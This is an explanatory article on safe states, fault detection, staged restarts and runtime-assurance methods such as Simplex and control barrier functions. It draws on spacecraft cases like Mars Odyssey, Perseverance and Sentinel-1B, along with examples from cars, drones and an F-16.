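# Safe states and recovery planning for autonomous systems that have stopped working

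## What a safe state is

When a spacecraft detects a problem that its own software cannot correct, it usually shuts down its instruments, turns its solar panels towards the Sun and waits for commands from Earth. Engineers call this a safe state, meaning a condition that causes no unacceptable harm and needs no immediate outside command to stay that way. Trains, factory machines, chemical plants and automated road vehicles also have safe states, and developers of AI systems now have to work out what theirs would be. After a system reaches a safe state, its operators still have to decide what condition to keep it in, how long it can stay there, and what they must know before they run it again.

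The operators of NASA's 2001 Mars Odyssey orbiter faced those decisions in November 2026. On 4 November the orbiter went into safe mode, the software and hardware configuration that puts a spacecraft into its safe state and keeps it there. *Perseverance and Mars Odyssey halt science over faults* (Jspace News, 2026) reports that engineers then found that one of its reaction wheels, which turn the spacecraft by changing speed and use no fuel, had stopped. Odyssey carries four of these wheels and needs three, and it had already lost one years before. With only two, it has to turn itself with its thrusters. After 25 years at Mars, it had enough hydrazine left to do this for one to two months, according to estimates that engineers were still refining.

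Odyssey left safe mode on 6 November, but its instruments stayed off while engineers tested the wheel. The wheel moved on command in one test, which was encouraging, but a wheel that has stalled once may stall again. If the thrusters have to point the orbiter, each week of testing also uses fuel. NASA hoped the orbiter would resume work in the last week of November, but as of 30 November there was no official word that it had, according to Techno-Science's *Series of failures on Mars*.

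### Faults, failures and holds

A fault is a defect or abnormal condition in a part. A corroded battery contact in a smoke alarm is a fault, and it can go unnoticed for months. A failure is the loss of a function that the system should provide, such as when the alarm stays silent while toast burns. *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (1997), the final draft of a widely used standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), makes nearly the same distinction.

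Whether a problem is a fault or a failure depends on the level being described, because a component's failure is a fault in the larger unit that contains it. When Odyssey first lost a wheel, the wheel had failed, but the orbiter only had a fault because the three remaining wheels were enough. After the stall of November 2026, the orbiter could no longer point without using fuel, and the loss of that function was a failure at the level of the orbiter as well.

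The IEC defines safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk", and a safe state as the state of the equipment when safety is achieved. A lawnmower with its blade at rest is in a safe state, although somebody could still trip over it. People have to judge which risks are acceptable, and their answer may differ between a mower in a locked shed and one in a school playground.

A hold is a period when people deliberately keep a system in its safe state while they diagnose the trouble and plan. A lift is on hold when it is kept at the ground floor with its doors open and a notice taped across them until the engineer comes. Holding time is how long a safe state can last without outside help. A full freezer in a power cut has a holding time of a day or two if nobody opens the door. Fuel, battery charge or stored cold fixes the holding time. People choose how long a hold lasts, but it becomes an emergency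 if it outlasts the holding time. Odyssey's holding time is the one to two months that its hydrazine would last.

Designers can handle a fault in two broad ways. A fail-safe system goes to a safe state. On many gas hobs, a sensor in the flame generates the small current that keeps the gas valve open. If the flame blows out or the sensor breaks, the current stops and a spring shuts the valve. A fail-operational system keeps performing its task. For example, a car with two separate hydraulic brake circuits can still brake when one leaks. The closest term to "fail-operational" in the IEC draft is "fault tolerance", the ability to keep performing a required function in the presence of faults or errors.

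The IEC deliberately left the concept of "fail safe" out of the standard. It reasoned that the concept may be useful where the ways of failing are well defined and complexity is fairly low, but the standard had to cover systems of every degree of complexity. The gas hob is a simple case because its designer can list the ways the sensor might break and check that each one shuts the valve. Nobody can write a complete list like that for a large piece of software, which is one reason to ask which faults the designers considered when someone calls a complex system fail-safe.

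### NASA's definition, part by part

NASA defines a spacecraft's safe state in its software design principles, in a note to a rule from its Ames Research Center. Each condition in the definition guards against a different way of losing the spacecraft: its temperature and orientation are stable, it can receive commands, it is transmitting a signal, it gains more power than it uses, and it needs no immediate command to stay healthy.

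Temperature comes first in the definition. Batteries and electronics work only within certain temperature limits, and hydrazine fuel freezes at about 2 °C, so a spacecraft that gets too cold may be unable to use it. *Self-Aid in Space* (Braun, 2016), an article for the US Air Force Safety Center, lists the loads that a satellite should shed to save power, including heaters, except those it needs to survive.

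Stable orientation matters because the solar panels have to face the Sun and the main antenna has to face Earth. After NASA lost contact with MAVEN, another of its Mars orbiters, engineers found fragments of data in radio recordings that showed the spacecraft rotating 2.7 times a minute, CBS News reported. A spacecraft not built to spin can hardly keep its panels and antenna pointed correctly while spinning. The spin may have been a result of the original problem rather than its cause, which a review board was still trying to find.

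The rules treat receiving and transmitting as separate requirements. Braun says the command receiver is the one subsystem that should never be off, since people on the ground cannot repair a satellite that can't receive commands. The transmitter may do much less than the receiver. NASA's rules require at least a carrier, a radio tone without data, and the version from its Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) allows the signal to be intermittent as long as its timing is predictable. Controllers then know when to listen and can tell a scheduled silence from one that indicates a problem.

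Failing to meet the power requirement destroys a system more slowly than failing to meet any of the others. Braun describes what happens to a satellite without a working safe mode. A wheel or a piece of software goes wrong, the satellite drifts, and its panels no longer point at the Sun, so the battery drains. By the time the experts respond, there may be too little power left for the radio to receive the command that would have saved the satellite. A safe state that used even slightly more power than it gained would end the same way, only later.

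"No immediate command" means that the spacecraft must manage alone for some period. JPL bases that period on the schedule of radio contacts and gives 14 days as typical, though the figure varies with the project and the phase of the mission. One missed contact should not be enough reason to declare an emergency. JPL also requires the spacecraft to detect and respond to faults while it is already in its safe state, because an operator's mistake may have caused the stop. In that case, no part has broken, and the spacecraft should still be able to survive a part failure.

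The Ames note adds that a safe state preserves vital resources. JPL argues that restoring a lost function is not enough if the result still threatens the rest of the mission, such as by using up consumables. Odyssey's thrusters, for example, restore its ability to point but use up its propellant.

All of this protects the spacecraft. IEC's definitions concern harm to people, directly or through damage to property or the environment, and a probe in deep space has nobody near it to hurt. The two definitions agree only if losing the spacecraft counts as an unacceptable harm in itself. Its owners would certainly say it does, but for a lorry or a chemical reactor, protecting the equipment and protecting bystanders can require different actions, and a definition borrowed from spaceflight would then put the equipment first. Even for spacecraft, NASA's definition of a safe state depends on the phase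 of the mission, and during some critical manoeuvres the spacecraft has to keep going until the manoeuvre is complete.

### Passive and actively maintained safe states

A train standing on level track with its brakes applied is in a passive safe state, one that persists with nothing running. The train stays still if the driver leaves or the power fails. Even if the brakes slowly lose their grip, it stays still because the track is level.

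Whether a system is safe depends on its environment as well as its own properties (Fowler, 2022, *IEC 61508 Viewpoint on System Safety in the Transport Sector*). A stopped train may be safe on level track, but on a steep gradient it is safe only while the brakes hold. In a tunnel filling with smoke, staying still may be the worst option.

An aircraft in flight has no passive safe state. Steady level flight is safe only while somebody or something controls the aircraft and the engines have fuel. This is an actively maintained safe state, one that persists only while some control, power supply, cooling, guarding or supervision keeps working. A note to IEC's definition says that some safe states exist only under continuous control, which may be needed briefly or indefinitely, and that equipment may have to pass through several intermediate safe states before reaching the final one. A pilot with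 a stuck flap does something similar, first settling the aircraft in level flight, then circling while the crew works through its checklists, and then landing, though the aircraft is safe with nobody in it only once it is parked.

A spacecraft in safe mode, like an aircraft, depends on working machinery to stay safe. Its heaters cycle on and off, a control system keeps its solar panels facing the Sun, and its receiver draws power the whole time. NASA requires that the spacecraft need no immediate command from people, but the machinery it depends on can still be flawed. NASA's investigation board found that a technically flawed safe mode in the attitude control system, which keeps a spacecraft pointed in the right direction, directly caused the loss of the Lewis spacecraft. The operators had relied on that unproven mode and had not monitored the spacecraft well enough.

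Passive and actively maintained safe states differ in what operators must do during a hold. With a passive safe state, they only have to leave the system alone and make sure that others do too. With an actively maintained one, they must keep certain functions running, each with its own faults and holding time. It is less clear whether a halted AI system can have a passive safe state, even if it has an off switch.

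### "Switched off" and "safe"

For many machines the two properties coincide. The ILO Encyclopaedia, the International Labour Organization's reference work on occupational safety, gives the example of a protection system that cuts power to a machine's electric motor when the machine runs too fast. The moving parts then come to rest, which removes the danger. People used to such machines may reasonably expect an off switch to make things safe.

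Switching a system off is unsafe when its power was holding back a danger. Cutting an airliner's engines and controls at cruising height, for example, would leave everyone aboard in mortal danger. In Popular Science's *How ‘safe mode’ protects space telescopes like Hubble and TESS*, the astronomer Sam Factor compares a telescope in safe mode to a house whose owners are away on a winter holiday. The lights and computer are off, but the heating stays on low to keep the pipes from freezing, and the refrigerator keeps running. If the owners turned off all the power, the pipes could burst and the food would spoil.

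Turning a system off doesn't necessarily make it safe, because some of its parts may be preventing harm. A designer has to work out what each part is currently preventing. Braun counts a spacecraft's computer, which might seem essential, among the least critical systems to keep running during an emergency, because complex software may itself be the source of the trouble. She would rather rely on simple hardware circuits for the spacecraft's survival.

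### What the time is for

A safe state gives people time to repair the system but does not repair it. The full process has five stages: detecting the fault, entering the safe state, holding it, diagnosing the cause, and restarting. Diagnosis happens during the hold, so the holding time limits how thorough the diagnosis can be.

Odyssey went through all five in June 2012. On 8 June, one of the three wheels then in use stuck for a few minutes. The spacecraft detected the odd movement and put itself into safe mode, which SciTechDaily reported meant pointing at Earth on that occasion. In JPL's *Mars Odyssey Mission Status Report*, mission manager Chris Potts described the spacecraft as safe and the problem as limited to a single wheel, while his team planned what to do. According to JPL's *Longest Lived Mars Orbiter Is Back in Service*, engineers judged the wheel unreliable and switched to a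 spare, unused since before the 2001 launch. Odyssey turned back towards Mars using the spare on 16 June, and it returned to full service after two weeks of careful steps.

Some holds last much longer. MAVEN spent three months in safe mode in 2022 because of trouble with its motion sensors. According to the science journalist Meghan Bartels, it came out only after the team supplied a new program for keeping it stable. A telescope in safe mode makes no observations, and some of those it misses can't be made later because the event is over or the target has moved too close to the Sun.

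Switching to a backup may not restore full function, because the backup can be faulty too. On 30 October 2026, the main relay radio on NASA's Perseverance rover went silent, and the rover automatically switched to an identical spare and entered safe mode. After bringing the rover out of safe mode, engineers reviewed the diagnostic data and found that the spare was transmitting at about half the power it should, Jspace News reports, so they stopped using both radios.

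A system can be restarted before anyone has found out why it stopped. The planet-hunting telescope TESS went into safe mode on 8 April 2024. A botched restart left it with a malfunctioning reaction wheel and put it back into safe mode on 23 April. According to Popular Science, the team fixed the wheel problem and resumed operations on 3 May, while still investigating what had stopped the telescope on 8 April.

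## How a system detects a fault and decides to stop

Detecting a fault takes much less information than explaining one, so a system can stop before anyone knows what went wrong, as TESS did in April 2024. To detect a fault, the computer needs a measurement, a prediction of what that measurement should be, and a limit on how far the two may differ.

### Measurements, predictions and residuals

Suppose a pump fills a tank at 10 litres a minute. After six minutes the tank should hold 60 litres more, but the gauge shows a rise of only 48. Engineers call the measurement minus the prediction a residual, and here it is minus 12 litres. Even a working pump runs a little fast or slow, and gauges are never exact, so the residual is hardly ever zero. The designer picks a threshold, say 5 litres either way, and the alarm sounds only when the residual goes beyond it.

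The simplest prediction is that a measurement will stay within a fixed limit. Sintes Arroyo, Gison and O'Connell (2025), in *Expect the best, plan for the worst*, describe such a limit on Sentinel-1B, a European radar satellite that they helped to operate. During manoeuvres its software checks that no reaction wheel turns faster than 385 radians per second, or about 3,700 revolutions a minute. It also checks the attitude error, which is the angle between the satellite's intended and actual pointing directions. A fixed limit on direction would be useless because the satellite often turns on command, so the predicted direction has to change with each commanded turn.

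Better predictions allow tighter thresholds. If the pump slows down as the tank fills and the designer's model ignores this, a healthy pump will produce a residual every time. The threshold then has to be wide enough to allow that residual, so the system will also miss a small leak.

One bad reading is usually a poor reason to act, so many monitors count consecutive bad readings and respond only when the count reaches a set number. In *Fault Protection Techniques in JPL Spacecraft*, Morgan calls this counter a persistence filter and gives three uses for it. It keeps a brief glitch from triggering a response, gives equipment time to start up, and lets another monitor, perhaps one closer to the fault, detect it first.

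### Finding the faulty part

The missing 12 litres could mean a weak pump, a leaking tank or a bad gauge. Working out which part is at fault is called isolation, and it generally takes more measurements than detection does. If a flow meter at the inlet reads 8 litres a minute, the pump is probably weak. If it reads 10, the pump is fine, but somebody would still have to weigh the tank to tell a leak from a bad gauge. Engineers can isolate a fault only if they have enough measurements to distinguish its pattern of residuals from those of other faults.

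A fault is harder to isolate when one part's behaviour affects another's, because the part that triggers the alarm may not be the one at fault. In July 2023, Sentinel-1B was firing four thrusters together to lower its orbit when a reaction wheel exceeded its speed limit and the satellite went into safe mode. The thrusters had worn unevenly, so their combined push was turning the satellite, and the wheels had to spin faster and faster to hold it steady.

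The wheels had also masked the fault by cancelling the disturbance, which kept the satellite pointing where it should and the attitude error small. When the Sentinel-1B team later simulated a complete thruster failure, the attitude error crossed its limit but the wheels stayed below theirs. Which alarm came first therefore depended on how badly the thruster had failed as well as on which part was at fault.

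According to Morgan, JPL's designers deal with this partly by assuming that only one fault happens at a time, so their software counts any further alarms during the response as symptoms of the first fault. This keeps the spacecraft's behaviour predictable, and the hardware design supports the assumption by preventing a fault in one unit from spreading to its spare. The assumption fails if two parts break within minutes of each other.

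Sometimes the computer cannot isolate the fault and has to try remedies in turn. The Saturn probe Cassini carried a timer that counted down from a preset value, usually several days, and restarted whenever a command arrived from Earth. If it reached zero, the cause could have been a broken antenna on the ground, radio interference, a spacecraft pointing the wrong way or a receiver switched off by mistake. The software would first put Cassini in safe mode and point its main antenna at the Sun, then wait 15 hours for a command. It would then swap one piece of radio equipment at a time, waiting five to seven hours after each change, and finally switch to the spare main computer. It would repeat this cycle until a command got through, then stay in the configuration that had worked.

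### Perseverance's missing heartbeat

A very simple monitor put the Perseverance rover into safe mode on 30 October 2026 (NASA, 2026). The rover's relay radio sends the main computer a regular electronic ping, called a heartbeat. "Every time it hears the ping, it resets a counter," explained project manager Steven Lee (Discover Magazine, 2026). After 25 missed pings, or roughly 100 seconds, the computer changes radios.

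Discover Magazine says the silence began at the end of the rover's workday, but MeteoWeb's *Guasti su Marte* (2026) says it began when the radio came on for the day's operations. If MeteoWeb is right, the count also had to allow for a radio that was still starting up.

If the heartbeat stops, the fault could equally be a bad connection between the radio and the computer, or a problem with the computer's own input. Swapping radios is still a sensible first response, since a spare is available and easy to try. While a radio is running, its heartbeat shows only that it can send pings. It may still be transmitting below full power, as the spare was, and engineers on Earth had to discover that problem.

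### How many missed pings to wait for

A designer could set the counter at three, and the computer would catch a dead radio in 12 seconds. But a healthy radio may occasionally miss a ping, and with a low setting, a few chance misses in a row would trigger a needless swap. If each ping goes missing independently with probability p, the designer can calculate how long the computer will run, on average, before a needless swap.

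To record n misses in a row, the computer must first record n − 1 in a row and then wait for one more ping. With probability p that ping is missing too, and the count is complete. Otherwise the count goes back to zero. Writing E(n) for the expected number of pings, this gives

E(n) = E(n − 1) + 1 + (1 − p)E(n)

and, since E(0) is zero, the solution is

E(n) = (1 − pⁿ) / ((1 − p)pⁿ).

With p = 0.1, the answers for one to five misses are 10, 110, 1,110, 11,110 and 111,110 pings. At four seconds a ping, they become:

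| Misses in a row before the swap | Time to catch a dead radio | Average time to a false trip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 seconds | 40 seconds |
| 2 | 8 seconds | 7 minutes |
| 3 | 12 seconds | 74 minutes |
| 4 | 16 seconds | 12 hours |
| 5 | 20 seconds | 5 days |

Each extra miss adds four seconds of delay and makes false trips about ten times rarer, which looks like a good trade-off. The numbers are only illustrative, and a radio that lost a tenth of its pings would be working badly. Even at that loss rate, the same formula gives a setting of 25 an average of about 10¹⁸ years between false trips, roughly a hundred million times the age of the universe, which is far more protection against chance than any system needs.

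In practice, misses are rarely independent, because a busy processor or a burst of interference wipes out several pings together. Suppose misses still make up a tenth of all pings, but nine times out of ten one miss is followed by another, so that silences last ten pings on average. A system set to trip after 25 misses in a row would then trip falsely about every 83 minutes, hardly better than one set to trip after three when misses are independent. A designer therefore needs to know how long harmless silences last, and the overall share of missed pings is a poor guide to that.

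How long a system can wait before responding to a fault depends on how quickly the fault does damage. A parked rover can lose its relay radio for 100 seconds without harm, but in the Sentinel-1B simulations of a dead thruster, the software had to stop the burn within about half a minute. False alarms can also do damage, since each one starts an unnecessary response. In June 1998, a false trigger helped start the chain of events in which controllers lost contact with SOHO, a solar observatory. JPL guards against endless false alarms by making nearly every automatic response switch itself off after its last action. The response to lost commands is the exception, because a spacecraft that stopped listening for commands from Earth would be lost permanently.

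### Responses in order of severity

JPL automates a response only where people on the ground could not act, or could not act in time. Morgan gives the example of a valve on Cassini that fails to close after the spacecraft has raised the pressure in its fuel tanks. Signals from Saturn take well over an hour to reach Earth, so the pressure could reach a catastrophic level before the first warning arrived. When a fault develops more slowly, the ground team decides what to do.

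Where the computer does act alone, designers usually give it a series of responses, and it starts with the mildest that might work. It can retry the operation, which is enough if a passing glitch caused the error. It can also swap the suspect unit for a spare, or stop only the activity that is causing trouble. If none of these is enough, or if the designers provided no milder step, it puts the whole system into its safe state. Sentinel-1B's standard software follows roughly this order. It first tries to recover while running, then changes the unit, then restarts the central software, and each further restart takes the satellite to a more basic safe mode.

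Going straight to the safe state carries risks. In safe mode Sentinel-1B cannot change its orbit, so it cannot avoid a collision with another satellite or a piece of debris. Restoring its ability to manoeuvre typically takes a full working day. Controllers have to fit the work into radio contacts of about ten minutes each, and every step involves equipment the satellite depends on, so a mistake could do harm.

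### Sentinel-1B stops a burn and stays out of safe mode

Until July 2023, if a wheel ran too fast or the satellite turned too far during a burn, Sentinel-1B's software went directly to safe mode because it had no milder response. The satellite's radar had lost power in December 2021, and the European Space Agency was lowering its orbit so that it would burn up in the atmosphere within 25 years. To speed this up, controllers were using the four thrusters that had previously only controlled its orientation. By the time the satellite entered safe mode, one of the four produced 0.47 newtons and the others between 0.56 and 0.58, though each was designed to produce 1 newton.

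The flight team had already prepared a way to interrupt burns at a later stage, when the thrusters would run out of fuel at different moments. They adapted it to the uneven thrusters. New monitors checked the same measurements as the safe-mode monitors but had tighter limits, so that they would trip first. If one did, the software would stop the thrusters, block all orbit manoeuvres still waiting in memory, and switch off both sets of thrusters. The safe-mode monitors stayed in place as a backup in case the burn didn't stop in time. Controllers could disable the new monitors before a collision-avoidance manoeuvre, when stopping half-way might be worse than carrying on.

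The team then had to choose the limits. In a simulation of the July burn, a wheel-speed limit of 250 radians per second stopped the thrusters after 389 seconds. The wheel kept speeding up for a while but never reached the old limit of 385. But the new response failed in a simulation of a completely dead thruster. It only had a limit on wheel speed, and the attitude error reached the safe-mode value of 0.1 radians, nearly six degrees, before the wheel reached its limit. The team added limits on the attitude error and on how fast it was growing. Limits set at half or a fifth of the safe-mode values failed, but a tenth worked. For the attitude error, that was still about three times the disturbances in a normal burn.

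With these limits, the software stopped the burn after 24 to 30 seconds whichever of the four thrusters had failed, and the simulated satellite never entered safe mode. The team did not test two thrusters failing together.

Controllers installed the new response in September 2023. It stopped real burns on 12, 26 and 31 October and on 12 December, between 110 and 236 seconds after they began, and the satellite stayed out of safe mode each time. Recovery then took one engineer and one radio contact, whereas recovery from safe mode takes at least four people.

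Sintes Arroyo and colleagues count all four as prevented safe modes. They are probably right about most of them, but nobody can check, because the new limit on the attitude error was a tenth of the old one, and a disturbance that crossed the new limit might never have reached the old one. It is clearer that the response did what the team wanted afterwards, since no wheel or pointing problem put Sentinel-1B into safe mode again and the satellite reached its target orbit in February 2024.

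### Restarts that rely on less saved data

Autonomous systems commonly restart their computer after a serious software fault, whether a programming error caused it or radiation altered the memory. A restart works only if it clears the bad data. If a damaged document crashes a word processor that reopens it at every launch, the program will keep crashing. NASA's Spirit rover got stuck in this kind of loop in 2004.

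The design rules in NASA's *Initialization* require each restart attempt to rely on less saved data than the one before. The first may keep the spacecraft's stored orientation, time, equipment settings and file locations. If it fails, any of these could be the cause, so the software discards more of them at each attempt until it reaches a starting configuration that engineers know completely and have tested. This is more complicated than starting from that configuration every time, but it avoids throwing away good data after every minor error. Without that data, the spacecraft might have to find the Sun again and wait for people to restore its settings.

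The method requires the software to keep a record of its failed attempts, or it will repeat the same one forever. That record is itself saved data and could be wrong. Designers also need a complete list of everything that survives a restart, because a single forgotten item could bring the fault back at every level, however much else the software had discarded.

Extra copies of saved data don't necessarily help. After Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter launched, engineers found that a solar flare could corrupt all of its identical file systems at once while the spacecraft was dipping into the Martian atmosphere to change its orbit. If it had needed those files to enter safe mode or restart, NASA could have lost the mission. JPL's rules call for a minimal version of the software that can start without its riskier resources, and some missions have carried a separate version that works without any file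 system.

NASA also requires the software to record its progress through each restart attempt and send that record to Earth. If the second restart fails and the third succeeds, the data the software discarded between them is a good place for engineers to start looking for the cause.

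## When a backup controller can still reach safety

A fallback that works as designed can still fail if it starts too late. The Sentinel-1B team found tight enough limits by trying different values in simulation. Engineers can also use control theory to calculate how long a system can wait before a given fallback can no longer bring it to safety.

### A car that can and can't stop

Suppose a car is heading towards a stationary obstacle at speed v, and its backup controller can do only one thing, which is to brake hard in a straight line. The brakes take a time τ to bite, and the car covers a distance vτ while it waits. Slowing at a steady rate a, it then needs another v²/(2a) to stop. The backup controller can prevent a collision if the distance d to the obstacle satisfies

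d ≥ vτ + v²/(2a).

At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with a delay of half a second and braking of 5 m/s², the car travels 10 metres during the delay and 40 while braking, or 50 metres in all.

Suppose a fault halves the braking to 2.5 m/s². The braking distance doubles to 80 metres, and the total stopping distance becomes 90 metres. Before the fault, a car 60 metres from the obstacle could have stopped with 10 metres to spare. After it, even if the car responds immediately, it will travel 10 metres before the brakes take effect and hit the obstacle at about 12 m/s. The fault has changed which speeds and positions the car can recover from.

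The recoverable set of a backup controller contains every state from which that controller can still bring the system to a safe state. For the car, it is every combination of speed and distance that satisfies the inequality. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (Abdi, Mancuso and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes this set from the larger set of admissible states, which currently break no safety rule. A car moving at 20 m/s ten metres from a wall is in an admissible state because it has not hit anything, but the state is not recoverable because the car cannot stop in time.

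### Sets that a system cannot leave

A marble released halfway up the side of a bowl will roll back down, but one flicked upwards from the same spot may fly over the rim. To predict whether the marble will stay in the bowl, we need to know its speed as well as its position. The combinations of position and speed that leave it too little energy to reach the rim form an invariant set, which means that once the marble's position and speed are in the set, they stay in it.

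*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives the formal definitions. A set is forward invariant if a system that starts in it stays in it from then on. The marble stays without a controller, but most machines need one. A set is control invariant if at least one controller would make it forward invariant.

The braking car shows why invariance is useful. Once the brakes take hold, a car travelling at speed v with constant deceleration a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. As the car slows, this stopping distance shrinks at the same rate as the distance to the obstacle, so the spare distance stays the same until the car stops. If the car has two metres to spare when the brakes take hold, it will stop two metres from the obstacle, and we can work this out without simulating the whole stop.

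### The ellipsoid

With many variables, the exact recoverable set is usually too hard to calculate, so engineers look for a simpler shape that fits inside it. They often choose an ellipsoid, an oval in as many dimensions as the system has variables, and write it as

x'Px ≤ 1.

Here x lists the system's deviations from its target, such as its distance off course and its sideways speed. P is a table of weights that sets how much each deviation counts, alone and in combination with the others. Multiplying them out gives a single score, which is 0 when the system is on target and 1 at the edge of the ellipsoid.

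Berrueta, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Recoverability, Not Invariance*, used a two-variable version on a driverless racing car. If e is the car's distance in metres from a cautious racing line, and s is how fast that distance is changing in metres per second, the car is inside the set when

0.5e² + 1.5s² ≤ 1.

A car that isn't drifting can be up to 1.41 metres off the line, and a car on the line can drift at up to 0.82 m/s. Checking these two limits separately would accept a car one metre off the line and drifting at 0.7 m/s, but its score is 0.5 + 0.735, or about 1.24, so it is outside the set.

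The ellipsoid is invariant if the backup controller always lowers the score. The system could leave only if its score rose above 1, and the backup controller is lowering the score when it equals 1. Abdi and colleagues describe how to find such an ellipsoid. Engineers approximate the machine with linear equations, then have a computer search for the controller's settings and the weights in P together. In any accepted solution, the score must fall whenever the backup controller is running, and every point in the ellipsoid must obey the safety rules. Engineers can also require that the controller never demand more than the motors or brakes can deliver.

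An ellipsoid is quick to check but often smaller than it needs to be. The racing car's formula squares s, so it gives the same score to a car drifting back towards the line as to one drifting away. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes fixed ellipsoids as conservative for nonlinear systems, whose response is not proportional to the command. One alternative is to calculate whether the machine can still recover while it runs, with a stored safe plan in case the calculation takes too long. Berrueta and colleagues instead bend the ellipsoid to fit. In a two-variable test problem with a known exact answer, their shape covered 82.9% of the largest area that any controller could have kept safe. A set that is too small is safer than one that is too large, because it only makes the backup take over sooner than necessary.

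### Simplex, step by step

The best-known way of using a recoverable set is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, described in his 2001 paper *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. According to Crenshaw (2008), whose dissertation Sha supervised, the architecture combines two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. It is somewhat older than Sha's paper. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems*, published in 2017, dates it to 20 years before its own publication.

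Simplex has three parts. A complex controller performs well but has not been proved safe. A simple controller performs less well, but engineers have verified it and know its recoverable set. A monitor, also verified, chooses between the two.

In the version that Abdi and colleagues describe, the simple controller, the complex controller and the monitor run in a fixed order many times a second. The simple controller first queues its command for the motors or brakes. The complex controller then calculates its own command. The monitor works out what would happen if the machine followed the complex controller for one more step and the simple controller from then on. If that would break no safety rule, the monitor replaces the queued command with the complex controller's. Otherwise it leaves the simple controller's command in place. If the complex controller crashes or runs late, a safe command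 is already in the queue.

A monitor that looks one step ahead switches before the machine reaches the edge of the recoverable set. Suppose the car's monitor runs every tenth of a second and the complex controller could accelerate at up to 3 m/s². In one step the car could travel two metres and reach 20.3 m/s. It would then need 51.4 metres to stop, so the monitor has to switch at about 53.4 metres. If it waited until 50, the next step could leave the car too close to stop in time. A simpler rule, which *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls common, is to shrink the recoverable set by the furthest the system could move in one step and to switch as soon as the system leaves the smaller set.

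If every step that starts in the recoverable set also ends there, the machine never leaves it, whatever the complex controller does, even if that controller is a neural network that nobody fully understands. Engineers have used the method for systems as complicated as the automated landing of an F-16 fighter.

The original Simplex protects only against faults in the complex controller. If an operating system crash also stops the simple controller and the monitor, nothing is left to keep the machine safe. Abdi and colleagues propose a hardware timer that restarts the whole computer from read-only memory when a critical task is late. This works only if the computer can restart and rerun the task before its deadline. If the car's computer spent half a second restarting before the car could brake, the car would need 60 metres to stop instead of 50.

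### Runtime assurance and control barrier functions

Simplex is one form of runtime assurance, which means supervising a controller while it runs and overriding it when necessary. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, a system that stops military jets from flying into the ground. When it predicts a collision, it rolls the wings level and pulls the nose up. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) points out that runtime assurance needs a backup and a condition for switching to it, so an alarm alone is not runtime assurance.

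Some designs have no verified backup controller. Their software keeps calculating a complete safe path from the current position, and if it can't find a new one, the machine follows the last one it found.

Simplex switches abruptly, while a control barrier function can intervene gradually. This is a function h that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. The usual rule is

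dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive number that the designer chooses. In words, the margin may shrink, but it has to shrink more slowly as it gets smaller, and at zero it can't shrink at all. At every moment the software looks for the command closest to the one the main controller wanted that still obeys the rule.

For the car, the margin h could be the distance to the obstacle minus the 50 metres the car needs to stop from its present speed. With α equal to 1 per second, a margin of 5 metres may shrink by at most 5 metres a second. A car holding a steady 20 m/s loses 20 metres of margin every second, so the software would begin to slow it when the margin fell to 20 metres, which is 70 metres from the obstacle. Simplex would let the car continue at full speed until it was about 53 metres from the obstacle and then brake hard. A larger α brings these two braking points closer together.

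It can be very hard to find a suitable h for a machine whose motors and brakes have limits. Singletary and colleagues avoid this by calculating it in flight from a backup manoeuvre. Starting from the aircraft's present state x, their software simulates the manoeuvre for a time T and calculates

h_I(x) = min{ h_b(φ(T, x)), min h(φ(θ, x)) for θ from 0 to T }.

Here φ(θ, x) is where the backup manoeuvre would take the aircraft after θ seconds, h is its margin from the safety limits along the way, and h_b is its margin inside a small set already known to be invariant. If h_I is positive, the aircraft can complete the manoeuvre without breaking a limit and end somewhere it can stay safe.

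They tested this on a modified F-16 in September 2024, completing fourteen test points in five flights. The backup manoeuvre was a level turn through 180 degrees. As h_I fell, the software shifted weight from the pilot's commands to the backup's. Pilots tried to fly through a floor of 18,700 feet, a ceiling of 22,700 feet and the edge of a permitted area, but the aircraft stayed within all three limits. It exceeded its g-force limit by fractions of a g, because the software limited the g-force it commanded and its model of how the aircraft would respond was too simple. The aircraft also bobbed up and down near the altitude limits when the pilot kept pushing against them, because the software left the pilot some control there.

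### A switch planned ahead

Berrueta and colleagues let the main controller run unchanged until a single planned switch to the backup. They compared this method with barrier functions in 20 simulated flights of a small drone past an obstacle whose exact size the drone wasn't given.

| Method | Safe flights | Average time to goal | Minimum clearance from obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard barrier function | 0 of 20 | – | – |
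| Backup barrier function | 20 of 20 | 6.7 seconds | 0.23 metres |
| Single planned switch | 20 of 20 | 5.2 seconds | 0.15 metres |

The standard barrier function did badly because it was set to avoid a ball 0.3 metres in radius, while the real obstacle measured between 0.66 and 0.80 metres from its centre to its surface, depending on the direction. The backup controller in the other two methods used a radius of 0.80 metres. The 20 collisions therefore reflect the wrong obstacle size and don't show that standard barrier functions are unsafe. The comparison between the other two methods is fairer, since they used the same main and backup controllers. The planned switch was 22.5% faster on average, though it passed closer to the obstacle.

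The racing car used the same approach in the rain, at speeds up to 20 m/s. The main controller followed an aggressive line, and the backup returned the car to the cautious one. The software predicted the car's motion five seconds ahead. In one corner it predicted that the car would cross the switching threshold in 1.68 seconds, and it scheduled the switch to happen in 0.75 seconds. The car made eight recoveries in 30 minutes, all successful. This is encouraging, but a system that failed one recovery in five would still have about a one-in-six chance of succeeding eight times in a row.

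The method gives no guarantee for switching back to the aggressive line. That would need a separate condition, which Berrueta and colleagues leave to future work.

### Passive and active fault-tolerant control

A recoverable set depends on what the machine can do, so a fault such as weak brakes can shrink it. Fault-tolerant control is the design of controllers that keep a system stable, or keep its loss of performance acceptable, after a part fails. It comes in two kinds.

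Passive fault-tolerant control uses one fixed controller, designed in advance to cope with a chosen range of faults without identifying which one has occurred. A passive design for the car would always allow for half-strength brakes, keeping 90 metres clear at 20 m/s. If only 50 metres were clear, it would limit the speed to about 14.6 m/s. This design responds to the fault without delay, but the car has to drive cautiously even when its brakes are at full strength.

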